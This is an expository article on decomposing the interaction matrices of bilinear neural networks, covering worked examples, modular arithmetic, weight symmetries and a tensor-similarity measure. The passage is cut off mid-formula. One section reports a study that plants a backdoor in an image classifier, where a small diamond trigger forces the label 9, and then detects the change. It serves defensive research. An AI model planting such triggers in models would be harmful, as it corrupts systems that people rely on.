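# Eigendecomposition and Singular Value Analysis of the Interaction Matrices That Neural Networks Learn

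## Interaction matrices, eigenvectors and singular vectors

An interaction matrix describes how a neural network combines two inputs, or two parts of one input, to produce one chosen output. The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly inputs i and j together raise that output. Eigendecomposition and singular value decomposition (SVD) split a matrix into simpler pieces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, apply both to interaction matrices in the hope that the pieces correspond to recognisable steps in the computation. The mathematics is exact for networks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication. Much of the evidence comes from small arithmetic problems, where the correct answer is known.

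### How a score for a pair becomes a matrix

A network that chooses among several answers first computes a number for each one, called its logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

Suppose the inputs are symbols, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 96. These are commonly one-hot encoded, which means the number 3 becomes a list of 97 entries with a 1 in the position for 3 and a 0 everywhere else. In this encoding, 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 90, so the network has to learn any arithmetic during training.

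Now take two inputs x and y, written as vectors, and a matrix M. The expression

xᵀMy = Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. If x and y are one-hot, with their 1s in places a and b, every term but one vanishes and the result is simply the entry M_ab. A score for pairs of symbols is therefore a table already, and the bilinear form extends the table to inputs that mix several symbols.

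So any network that takes two symbols and returns a logit has an interaction matrix for each answer, whatever its inner workings. One can find these matrices by running the network on every pair of symbols and recording the logits. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, did this for several kinds of network trained on arithmetic. In some architectures, one can also compute the matrices from the weights without running the network.

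The main example is the bilinear layer, D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where L and R are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies their outputs entry by entry, and D combines the products into the final outputs. Each hidden unit computes a product of two weighted sums of the input. Each output c is a weighted sum of these products, so it can always be written as xᵀM_c x for some matrix M_c. The stack of these matrices is the interaction tensor, and the input-output map they express is the learned operator. Different weights can produce the same operator. For example, doubling every entry of L and halving every entry of R changes both matrices but leaves every output the same.

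In xᵀM_c x, the same vector appears on both sides, so entries Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ both multiply xᵢxⱼ. Only their sum matters, so each can be replaced by their average, which gives the symmetric matrix Q = (M + Mᵀ)/2. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) makes this replacement throughout because symmetric matrices have much better-behaved eigenvectors. The same replacement would lose information in xᵀMy, which has two separate inputs, because M_ab and M_ba are scores for different questions (5 − 3 and 3 − 5, for instance).

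### The smallest example: multiplying two numbers

If the input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the output is their product, the symmetric interaction matrix Q has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0). Its diagonal is zero because the output has no x₁² or x₂² term. The two off-diagonal entries each contribute half of the x₁x₂ term.

An eigenvector of a square matrix Q is a nonzero vector v that the matrix only rescales, Qv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying a vector by this Q swaps its two entries and halves them. The vector (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1/2) and the vector (1, −1) becomes (−1/2, 1/2), so both are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues +1/2 and −1/2. By convention eigenvectors have length one, which gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

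Writing the output in terms of these two directions gives

x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

Two numbers can be multiplied by squaring their sum, subtracting the square of their difference, and dividing by 4. For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Both eigenvectors mix x₁ and x₂, and an eigenvector from a larger network may likewise look like an odd blend of two things.

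A pair of equal and opposite eigenvalues indicates a multiplication. The product of two weighted sums, (a·x)(b·x), has a symmetric matrix with at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (a·b + |a||b|)/2 and (a·b − |a||b|)/2. When a and b are perpendicular, a·b is zero and the eigenvalues are equal and opposite. When a and b coincide, the output is a square and the only nonzero eigenvalue is positive. Intermediate cases give two eigenvalues of opposite sign and unequal size. Conversely, for perpendicular unit vectors v and w, λ(v·x)² − λ(w·x)² factorises into the product λ((v + w)·x)((v − w)·x).

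### The two decompositions in general

A symmetric matrix of any size n behaves like the small one. The spectral theorem guarantees n perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, all with real eigenvalues, such that

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ and xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)².

The eigendecomposition is attractive for interpretability because it has no cross-terms. Each eigenvector v contributes its eigenvalue times the squared dot product of v with the input, and these contributions add up to the output. Because of the square, v and −v are equally good eigenvectors, and an input that points against v contributes as much as one that points along it. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the contribution raises or lowers the logit. Pearce and colleagues compare this behaviour to an exclusive-or, since an input that overlaps with only the positive or only the negative entries of v gives a large response,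 while overlaps with both cancel.

SVD applies to every matrix, square or not. It writes M as Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ, where the uᵢ are perpendicular to each other, as are the vᵢ, and the singular values σᵢ are never negative. If M acts as a linear map, it maps the input direction vᵢ to the output direction uᵢ with gain σᵢ. If M scores pairs, the score is xᵀMy = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y), and each term multiplies one measurement of x by one measurement of y.

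The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix. The sum of their squares is the matrix's energy, which equals the sum of its squared entries. Keeping only the r largest terms of the SVD gives a low-rank approximation, and no other matrix of rank r comes closer to the original in total squared error. Since trained matrices almost never have singular values of exactly zero, people usually quote an effective rank instead, which is the number of directions needed to reach a stated share of the energy. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 and energy 12. The first direction holds 75% of the energy, and it takes three to pass 90%, so the effective rank at that threshold is 3.

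Energy measures size, though, and the multiplication example shows how poorly it can measure function. Each of the two directions holds half the energy. One best rank-one approximation keeps the sum and drops the difference, which leaves (x₁ + x₂)²/4. This retains half the energy but no longer computes the product. It correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 1), but it gives 0 for (1, −1), where the product is −1, and 1/4 for (1, 0), where the product is 0.

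The choice of decomposition depends on the matrix. A symmetric matrix has both an eigendecomposition and a singular value decomposition, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Because the signs are lost, two different functions can have the same singular values. For example, the matrix for (x₁² + x₂²)/2 has 1/2 twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2. The matrix for x₁x₂ has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2. Both matrices have singular values 1/2 and 1/2.

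A square matrix that isn't symmetric is harder to interpret, because its eigenvalues can be complex and its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Suppose the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) maps two words to the logits of the same two words. The top-left entry is −1, so the first word lowers its own logit, even though the eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, which would suggest that words raise their own logits. The eigenvectors, along (1, 1) and (2, 3), are nearly parallel, so projecting onto them one at a time misrepresents the matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) warn of such cases in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. SVD avoids the problem, but it describes inputs and outputs with separate sets of directions. Unlike eigendecomposition, it also exists for rectangular matrices.

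The SVD of the matrix M in a pair score xᵀMy holds the same information as the eigendecomposition of a larger symmetric matrix Q. If the two inputs are joined into one vector z = (x, y), the score equals zᵀQz, where Q has zero blocks on its diagonal and M/2 and Mᵀ/2 off it. Each singular value σᵢ of M gives two eigenvalues of Q, +σᵢ/2 and −σᵢ/2, with eigenvectors (uᵢ, vᵢ)/√2 and (uᵢ, −vᵢ)/√2. So if a network only multiplies entries of x by entries of y, the eigenvalues of its Q must come in opposite pairs. The product x₁x₂ is the case in which M is the single number 1.

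If two eigenvalues are equal, the matrix determines only the plane that their eigenvectors span, and any rotation of those eigenvectors within the plane is equally valid. This is called degeneracy, and it also applies to equal singular values. Software still returns specific vectors, but a tiny change in the weights may make it return quite different ones. The interaction matrix of x₁x₂ has distinct eigenvalues, 1/2 and −1/2, so its eigenvectors are unique up to sign. Its singular values are equal, however, so an SVD that pairs (1, 0) with (0, 1) is as correct as one built from the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). When values are nearly equal, it makes sense to compare subspaces, since a match or mismatch between individual vectors may be an accident.

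### Modular arithmetic as a test

Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 97, the sum of 50 and 60 is 13, and their product is 90. A network for modular addition receives two residues a and b, which are integers from 0 to p − 1, and has to output their sum modulo p, the residue c. Modular multiplication is the same task with products.

These tasks suit the study of interaction matrices because, unlike for the concept of a cat in a photograph, we can write down the correct operator and compare the learned one with it. The inputs are also few enough to test them all. For p = 97 there are 9,409 ordered pairs, so we can check claims about what the network computes without relying on a sample.

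For addition and a chosen answer c, the correct interaction matrix has a 1 wherever a + b equals c modulo p and a 0 elsewhere. Matrices whose entries depend only on a + b modulo p are anti-circulant. Subtraction gives circulant matrices, whose entries depend only on b − a modulo p. Both kinds decompose into Fourier modes, which are cosine and sine waves over the residues with a whole number of cycles. Degeneracy is central to the subject because the correct matrices for both operations have exactly one 1 in every row and column, which makes all their singular values equal to 1.

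Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) helped make such operation tables a standard testbed in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on part of a table and tested it on the rest. They point out that because every element was an abstract symbol, multiplication of nonzero residues modulo a prime p is equivalent, for the network, to addition modulo p − 1. Each nonzero residue is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the two tasks differ only in the names of the symbols.

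Grokking, which gave the paper its title, is a long delay between fitting the training examples and getting unseen ones right. In a run on division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images and language, and also removed it from algorithmic tasks.

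### Where the idea came from

The use of SVD to explain what a network learns is older than the interest in interaction matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which apply several weight matrices in a row with nothing in between. The product of those matrices is a single linear map, but training it is a nonlinear process. They decomposed the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs and followed the strength u of each singular direction, which obeys

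τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where s is the singular value in the data and τ sets the speed of training. The solution is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises sharply and levels off at s. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong patterns come first. A network with N hidden units ends at the best rank-N approximation of the correlation matrix. The derivation needs uncorrelated inputs and specially aligned starting weights, although simulations from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves. Its larger limit is that a linear network cannot compute even x₁x₂.

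An attention head in a transformer scores pairs of positions in a text, and the scores determine how much information moves from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the relevant weights and showed that the score is a bilinear form on one-hot vectors for tokens (words or word fragments). With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a token-by-token matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so they looked for summaries. For the matrix that governs how a head affects the logits, they tried eigenvalues. Their models had only attention layers. They had made little progress on the transformer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and called this a major weakness of their work.

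In an ordinary MLP, which input features combine depends on which units switch on, and one has to run the input to find out. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers instead. A bilinear layer has a fixed weight for every pair of input features, and these weights form a tensor with three indices. Sharkey used this tensor to write out a complete formula for a one-layer transformer with attention and a bilinear MLP. Earlier experiments had found bilinear layers competitive in language models of about 120 million parameters, but Sharkey noted that their performance at larger scales was an open question.

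The note left it fairly open which directions in the tensor to examine. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) proposed choosing an output of interest, collapsing the tensor into the symmetric matrix for that output, and taking the matrix's eigenvectors. This method has remained in use, and a longer study by Pearce and colleagues (ICLR 2025) applied it to image classifiers and small language models.

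Nema and colleagues later returned to modular arithmetic with the method and connected it to the older theory. They derived that the singular directions of an interaction matrix grow independently of one another, much as in a deep linear network. The derivation assumes squared error, small starting weights and idealised continuous training, and they do not claim that the same separation will appear in perception or other unstructured tasks. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, analyse how training fits large tensors in general, and one of their simplest three-index targets is closely related to modular addition. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) extends the use of the symmetric matrix to autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input from a set of internal variables, and each variable has its own matrix.

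## Building an interaction matrix from trained weights

In a bilinear layer D(Lx ⊙ Rx), each hidden unit h has a row of L, a row of R and a column of D. If l_h and r_h are the two rows, the unit computes the product (l_h·x)(r_h·x), and the weight D_ch determines how much of this product goes into output c. Adding up the units gives

Σ_h D_ch (l_h·x)(r_h·x) = xᵀ(Σ_h D_ch l_h r_hᵀ)x,

so the interaction matrix is M_c = Σ_h D_ch l_h r_hᵀ. The term l_h r_hᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry (i, j) is entry i of l_h times entry j of r_h. The same sum in matrix form is Lᵀ diag(D_c) R, where diag(D_c) has row c of D on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The calculation uses only the weights and involves no approximation.

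### An example with two hidden units

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden unit has l = (1, 0) and r = (1, 4), so it computes x₁(x₁ + 4x₂). The second unit has l = r = (0, 1), so it computes x₂². Output 1 is the first product minus twice the second, so its row of D is (1, −2).

The outer product for the first unit has rows (1, 4) and (0, 0), and the outer product for the second has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted sum is M₁, with rows (1, 4) and (0, −2), which represents the function x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 2x₂². For the input (1, 1), the output is 3.

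Averaging M₁ with its transpose gives the symmetric matrix Q₁, with rows (1, 2) and (2, −2). Its eigenvalues are 2 and −3, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2), so the output is also

(2/5)(2x₁ + x₂)² − (3/5)(x₁ − 2x₂)².

For the input (1, 1), this is 18/5 − 3/5 = 3, as before. Neither eigenvector is a row of L or R. Without the averaging, the eigenvalues would have been 1 and −2, and the eigenvectors, along (1, 0) and (4, −3), would not have been perpendicular.

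### Why only the symmetric part counts

The averaging keeps the symmetric part Q of a matrix M and discards the antisymmetric part A = (M − Mᵀ)/2. When the same x multiplies A on both sides, A contributes nothing, because xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. In the example, A has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and contributes 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₁ = 0.

The function determines the symmetric part completely. Write f(x) for xᵀQx and eᵢ for the input with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Then Qᵢᵢ = f(eᵢ), and for i ≠ j

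Qᵢⱼ = (f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ))/2.

In the example, f is 1 at (1, 0), −2 at (0, 1) and 3 at (1, 1), so the off-diagonal entry is (3 − 1 + 2)/2 = 2, as expected. Mathematicians call this recovery polarisation. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function on all inputs exactly when their symmetric matrices are equal.

The number of eigenvectors need not even equal the number of hidden units. A unit multiplies two weighted sums, so it supplies at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) used this in *CP-MLPs* to prove that the smallest number of units that can produce a given symmetric matrix is the number of its positive eigenvalues or the number of its negative ones, whichever is larger. Q₁ has one of each, so one unit should be enough, and (x₁ + 4.45x₂)(x₁ − 0.45x₂) does equal output 1 up to rounding. The theorem applies to one output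 at a time, and a layer whose outputs share hidden units may need more units.

### Embeddings, output directions and biases

Most networks first multiply the input x by an embedding matrix E, which turns it into a vector of learned features. The bilinear layer receives Ex, so LE and RE take the place of L and R, and the matrix over the original inputs is EᵀM_cE. If another linear map P follows the layer, PD takes the place of D. With one-hot inputs, column a of E is the learned vector for symbol a, and entry (a, b) of EᵀM_cE gives the interaction between symbols a and b.

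We can take the eigenvectors of Q, which acts on embedded inputs, or of EᵀQE, which acts on the inputs themselves, and the results differ. Pearce and colleagues decomposed Q and then mapped each eigenvector v back to the pixels of an image as Eᵀv. The sum remains exact, since EᵀQE = Σᵢ λᵢ(Eᵀvᵢ)(Eᵀvᵢ)ᵀ. But the vectors Eᵀvᵢ generally have different lengths and are not perpendicular, so they are not the eigenvectors of EᵀQE, and the one with the largest λᵢ need not be the most important. Another advantage of decomposing EᵀQE is that it stays the same when E is replaced by BE, L by LB⁻¹ and R by RB⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B. These replacements also leave the function unchanged, but they can change the eigenvalues of Q a great deal.

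One is also free to combine outputs. An output direction u assigns a weight u_c to each output, and the corresponding interaction matrix is Σ_c u_c M_c. A single 1 in u selects one logit. Pearce and colleagues prefer this reduction to flattening the whole tensor into one large matrix, because u can be something with a known meaning, such as the direction for a digit class or a feature that a later layer uses. (A later section covers decompositions of the whole tensor.)

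Suppose the example network has a second output that adds the two products. Its symmetric matrix Q₂ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 3 and −1. The direction u = (1, −1) corresponds to the first output minus the second, so its matrix is Q₁ − Q₂, with rows (0, 0) and (0, −3). Although x₁ affects both logits, their difference is −3x₂², which does not depend on x₁.

A bilinear layer with biases multiplies (l_h·x + b_h) by (r_h·x + b′_h), so the biases add linear terms as well as a constant. Appending a 1 to the input turns the biases into ordinary weights and adds one row and one column to the interaction matrix. For example, (x₁ + 1)(x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂ − x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its symmetric matrix over (x₁, x₂, 1) has 1/2 in the two entries for x₁x₂, −1/2 in the two that pair x₁ with the constant, 1/2 in the two that pair x₂ with the constant, and −1 in the bottom-right corner.

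Without biases, the layer gives the same output for x and −x. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, where they trained small bias-free layers to find the second-largest of four numbers. Accuracy passed 90% on the three kinds of input that were not symmetric about zero. It stalled at about 50% or lower on the six symmetric kinds, because reversing all the signs turns the second-largest number into the second-smallest. Adding biases doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such distinctions well. In the experience of Pearce and colleagues, training often produces networks that rely on quadratic patterns in the data instead of the biases.

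### Two separate inputs

A network for modular arithmetic receives two residues, x and y. If L acts only on x and R only on y, the score is xᵀM_c y, and M_c has to stay as it is, without averaging. Other networks join the inputs into one vector z = (x, y) and apply both L and R to all of it. Each row then splits into a part for x and a part for y, and multiplying out the product of two such rows gives terms in x alone, terms in y alone, and cross-terms. Collecting the cross-terms gives

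M = Σ_h D_ch (l_h^x (r_h^y)ᵀ + r_h^x (l_h^y)ᵀ),

where the superscripts mark the part of the row that acts on x or y.

If only the cross-terms are present, the symmetric matrix for z is again Q = [[0, M/2], [Mᵀ/2, 0]], with eigenvalues in pairs ±σᵢ/2. The pairing follows from the equations for matched singular vectors, Mvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and Mᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ. (These uᵢ are vectors over the inputs and have nothing to do with the output direction u.) Multiplying Q by the joined vectors gives

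Q(uᵢ, vᵢ) = (Mvᵢ/2, Mᵀuᵢ/2) = (σᵢ/2)(uᵢ, vᵢ)

Q(uᵢ, −vᵢ) = (−Mvᵢ/2, Mᵀuᵢ/2) = −(σᵢ/2)(uᵢ, −vᵢ).

If M has m rows, n columns and rank r, the nonzero eigenvalues form r pairs, and the other m + n − 2r eigenvalues are zero. In the output, the two squares from each pair combine into σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y), the corresponding term of the SVD.

The matrix M₁ from the example has singular values of about 4.56 and 0.44. If its two slots received separate inputs, the joined matrix would have eigenvalues of about ±2.28 and ±0.22. With the same input in both slots, the eigenvalues are 2 and −3. M₁ is the same in both cases, so choosing a decomposition requires knowing what each slot receives.

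Because x is one-hot, xᵢxⱼ is always zero when i and j differ, and xᵢ² equals xᵢ. In the block of Q that pairs x with itself, the off-diagonal entries therefore never affect the output for a valid input, and the diagonal entries add a score that depends only on the first residue. The same holds for the block that pairs y with itself, except that the score depends on the second residue.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, with the two numbers one-hot encoded and joined into 226 inputs. Leaving biases aside, each of its interaction matrices has 51,076 entries. Of these, 25,312 never affect the output because they pair different residues of the same number, which are never active together, but they still affect the eigenvalues of the full matrix. For such tasks, it is safer to add the single-residue scores to the rows and columns of M, the matrix of interactions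 between the two numbers, and take the SVD of the resulting complete table of logits.

### Many sets of weights, one operator

Decomposing L, R and D themselves can give different results for the same function, because rescaling L against R is only one of many changes that leave the function as it was. One can reorder the hidden units, as long as the rows of L and R and the columns of D move together. One can exchange l_h and r_h within any unit, which changes M_c but not its symmetric part. One can also multiply l_h by α and r_h by β and divide column h of D by αβ. For a layer with 64 hidden units, reordering and exchanging alone give up to 10¹⁰⁸ versions of the same network. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out the reordering and rescaling rules for ordinary hidden layers. With a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which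 replaces negative numbers with zero, the rescaling factor must be positive, whereas a bilinear unit allows any nonzero factor.

In the example, L is the identity matrix, and both of its singular values are 1. Multiplying l₁ by 10 and dividing r₁ by 10 changes the singular values of L to 10 and 1. Someone who decomposed L would now report one dominant direction, although the function is unchanged.

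Different sets of units can also be equivalent without being relabellings of each other. For example, two units that compute x₁² and x₂² have the same sum as two units that compute (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₁ − x₂)²/2. The symmetric interaction matrices stay the same under all of these changes, so the learned operator is the thing to decompose.

This problem affects metrics already in use. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines a family of metrics used to grade a network's layers from the weights alone, starting from the squared singular values of a stored weight matrix. The best known is α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the distribution of those squared values. Its proponents regard an α between 2 and 6 as the mark of a well-trained layer.

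For a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying one weight matrix by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling can make most of the metrics, including matrix norms, arbitrarily large or small. It does not affect α, so α was tested in experiments on trained networks. One layer at a time was replaced, either with its own values from before training or with new random values.

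The experiments started with 100 networks that classify handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The average α was between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. Returning the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting values reduced accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, but often moved α far out of the supposedly good range. Giving any layer fresh random values reduced accuracy to roughly chance, but a fair number of these networks kept an α of around 5. Randomising layers of two image models and two versions of the language model GPT-2 also revealed no useful relationship between α and performance. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, returning layers to their starting values raised α from an average of 4.8 to between 22 and 29. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to between 41% and 43% for three of the four types of layer, and to 33% for the fourth.

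The rescaling argument is exact, but replacing layers only roughly preserves the function. A digit classifier with a reset middle layer still agreed with the original on about 96% or 97% of test images, so some of the movement in α could in principle reflect a real change in the function. The ruined networks with a good α are harder to explain this way. Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend preferring measures that use data, but they tested the spectra of stored matrices, not interaction matrices. A symmetric interaction matrix also comes from the weights alone, but none of the exact symmetries can change it.

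### What the softmax leaves undetermined

The operator itself can still contain something that has no effect on behaviour. Classifiers usually convert their logits z_c into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Adding the same matrix N to every output's interaction matrix adds xᵀNx to every logit, so it also leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input x.

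Adding N can change the spectra greatly. If N is 10 times the identity matrix, the eigenvalues of Q₁ go from 2 and −3 to 12 and 7, so a contrast between two directions becomes a sum of two positive terms. If N is −Q₂, the second output's matrix becomes zero and the first has a single nonzero eigenvalue, −3. The network's probabilities therefore don't determine the rank of an output's matrix.

The softmax probabilities determine only the differences between logits, so they determine interaction matrices only for output directions whose weights add up to zero. For a classifier with the answers True and False, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the matrix for True minus False, the only direction that affects the probabilities. Their eigenvectors for individual digit classes each come from a single logit, so a matrix shared by all the classes could have influenced them.

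With many outputs, a reasonable convention is to subtract the average interaction matrix from each one, since this choice of N gives the smallest total energy. In the example, this leaves −1.5x₂² for output 1 and +1.5x₂² for output 2. For the correct matrices of modular addition, the average has 1/p in every entry. Subtracting it changes the constant direction's singular value from 1 to 0 and leaves the others at 1.

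Training may remove part of the shared matrix. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, tends to do this because the shared matrix makes the weights larger without reducing the error. A network trained with squared error on its logits, as in the derivation by Nema and colleagues, has no freedom to add a shared matrix, because the targets fix the logits themselves.

### Comparing two operators with tensor similarity

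Because the symmetric matrices identify the function, one can use them to test whether two networks compute the same thing. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed a measure called tensor similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two interaction tensors. For layers with symmetric matrices Q_c and Q′_c it is

sim = Σ_c ⟨Q_c, Q′_c⟩ / √(Σ_c ⟨Q_c, Q_c⟩ · Σ_c ⟨Q′_c, Q′_c⟩).

In the simplest version, ⟨Q, Q′⟩ multiplies matching entries and sums the products. The cosine similarity computed from it lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. This is because a cosine is 1 only when two vectors point the same way, and, by polarisation, proportional symmetric tensors correspond to proportional functions.

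Their preferred version uses

⟨Q, Q′⟩ = 2 Σᵢⱼ QᵢⱼQ′ᵢⱼ + tr(Q) tr(Q′),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the average of the product (xᵀQx)(xᵀQ′x) when the entries of x are independent standard normal numbers. The guarantee still holds, and the similarity now also tells how well the two networks' outputs agree on random Gaussian inputs, without any sampling. Nor does one need to build the interaction matrices. In the simplest version, the sum over outputs is half the trace of

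D[(LL′ᵀ) ⊙ (RR′ᵀ) + (LR′ᵀ) ⊙ (RL′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ,

where the second product takes care of units that have L and R exchanged. A similar calculation goes through deep networks layer by layer.

The guarantee applies to logits and ignores the softmax. The example network with matrices Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same probabilities as one with Q₁ − Q₂ and zero, but the Gaussian version of tensor similarity between them is only 0.40. Subtracting each network's average matrix from its own matrices first would raise the similarity to 1. Conversely, doubling all the logits makes a network's probabilities more extreme, but its similarity to the original stays at 1.

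For modular addition, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained their 64-unit layer on 60% of the 12,769 pairs of residues for 100,000 steps and compared saved copies of the network with one another. The similarities formed three blocks, which correspond to the initial state, memorisation of the training pairs, and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped, and its Fourier modes settled only near the end of training. The measure thus shows when the network changed, without requiring a full reverse-engineering, but it does not identify what the network learned. The guarantee covers only part of this network, because its normalisation layers divide by the size of a vector and so are not polynomial.

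In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a change that ordinary testing would miss. They trained a bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond and the label 9 added to 10% of the images. The network learned this backdoor, classifying 96% of marked images as a 9, and was 81% accurate on clean test images. For each similarity measure, the researchers calculated Δ, the average similarity between copies of the network that were both from before the change or both from after it, minus the average similarity between copies from opposite sides of the change.

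| What the measure compares | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Stored weights (matrix cosine) | 0.15 |
| Interaction tensors, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Interaction matrices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on marked images gives the clearest signal, but it requires knowing the trigger. Among the methods that don't, tensor similarity did best, and restricting it to single outputs pointed to the digit under attack. The test relied on copies of the network from before the change, which an auditor who receives only the finished network would not have. A high Δ shows only that the function changed, and the change may not be malicious.

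The choice of Gaussian inputs matters too. In the task with four numbers, the researchers compared tensor similarity with the actual similarity of outputs on nine kinds of input. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of them but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four numbers was always −10, probably because that number was almost never the answer and many of the weights had no effect on the result. The nine did not include one-hot inputs, for which about half the entries of the interaction matrix also have no effect on the output. A low similarity between two modular-addition networks could therefore come from differences in entries that no valid input uses.

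Tensor similarity also requires a polynomial network, one that computes its outputs using only multiplication and addition. Bilinear layers qualify, as does a form of attention that multiplies two linear attention patterns instead of applying a softmax to one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this form of attention in a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. Most current language models are not polynomial because they use functions such as ReLU and SwiGLU, so researchers have to estimate an operator from the model's behaviour.

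## What the decompositions show for modular addition

In a perfect network for addition modulo 5, let M₀ be the ideal matrix for the answer c = 0. The pairs that add up to 0 modulo 5 are (0, 0), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), so M₀ has a 1 in those five places and a 0 in the other twenty.

Multiplying a vector by M₀ leaves entry 0 in place, swaps entries 1 and 4, and swaps entries 2 and 3. A second multiplication undoes the first, so every eigenvalue is +1 or −1. If e₀ to e₄ are the one-hot vectors, then e₀, e₁ + e₄ and e₂ + e₃ are eigenvectors with eigenvalue +1, and e₁ − e₄ and e₂ − e₃ are eigenvectors with eigenvalue −1. All five singular values are 1.

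The Fourier modes are also eigenvectors. A cosine wave cos(2πfa/5) has the same value at a and −a, so the swaps leave it unchanged, while a sine wave changes sign. The constant vector and the cosines with one and two cycles therefore have eigenvalue +1, and the two sines have −1. The one-cycle cosine is e₀ + 0.31(e₁ + e₄) − 0.81(e₂ + e₃), a linear combination of the sparse eigenvectors. Either set is a valid eigenbasis of M₀. SVD allows even more choices, since any five perpendicular unit vectors can serve as the vᵢ, with uᵢ = M₀vᵢ.

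A larger modulus doesn't help. For p = 97, each ideal matrix has the eigenvalue +1 49 times and −1 48 times.

### Comparing two answers

The Fourier modes appear when we combine the matrices of two answers. M₀ sends residue b to −b, and M₁, the ideal matrix for c = 1, sends b to 1 − b. Applying M₀ and then M₁ sends b to 1 + b, so the product M₁M₀ is a cyclic shift, which moves every entry of a vector one place along and the last entry to the front.

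If a shift multiplies a vector by μ, five shifts multiply it by μ⁵. Five shifts also return every entry to its place, so μ⁵ = 1. The solutions are the fifth roots of unity, 1, 0.31 ± 0.95i and −0.81 ± 0.59i. They are distinct, so each eigenvector is unique up to a constant factor. The eigenvectors are the complex waves exp(2πifa/5), whose real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine. The shift rotates the plane spanned by the one-cycle cosine and sine by 72°, and the plane spanned by the two-cycle pair by 144°. The sparse vector e₁ + e₄ is no longer an eigenvector, because the shift turns it into e₂ + e₀.

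A shift isn't symmetric, but its eigenvectors are perpendicular, so it is safe to project onto them. A shift also preserves lengths, so its singular values are all 1, and the SVD loses the angles that distinguish the frequencies.

The Fourier modes are easier to identify for subtraction. The ideal matrix for a − b = c is a shift by c places, so when p is prime and c is not 0, the eigenvectors of a single matrix are enough to identify them.

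### The spectrum of a few frequencies

A network can answer every question correctly without reproducing the ideal table, as long as the right answer gets the largest logit. Trained networks often come close to

M_c[a, b] = Σ_f A_f cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p),

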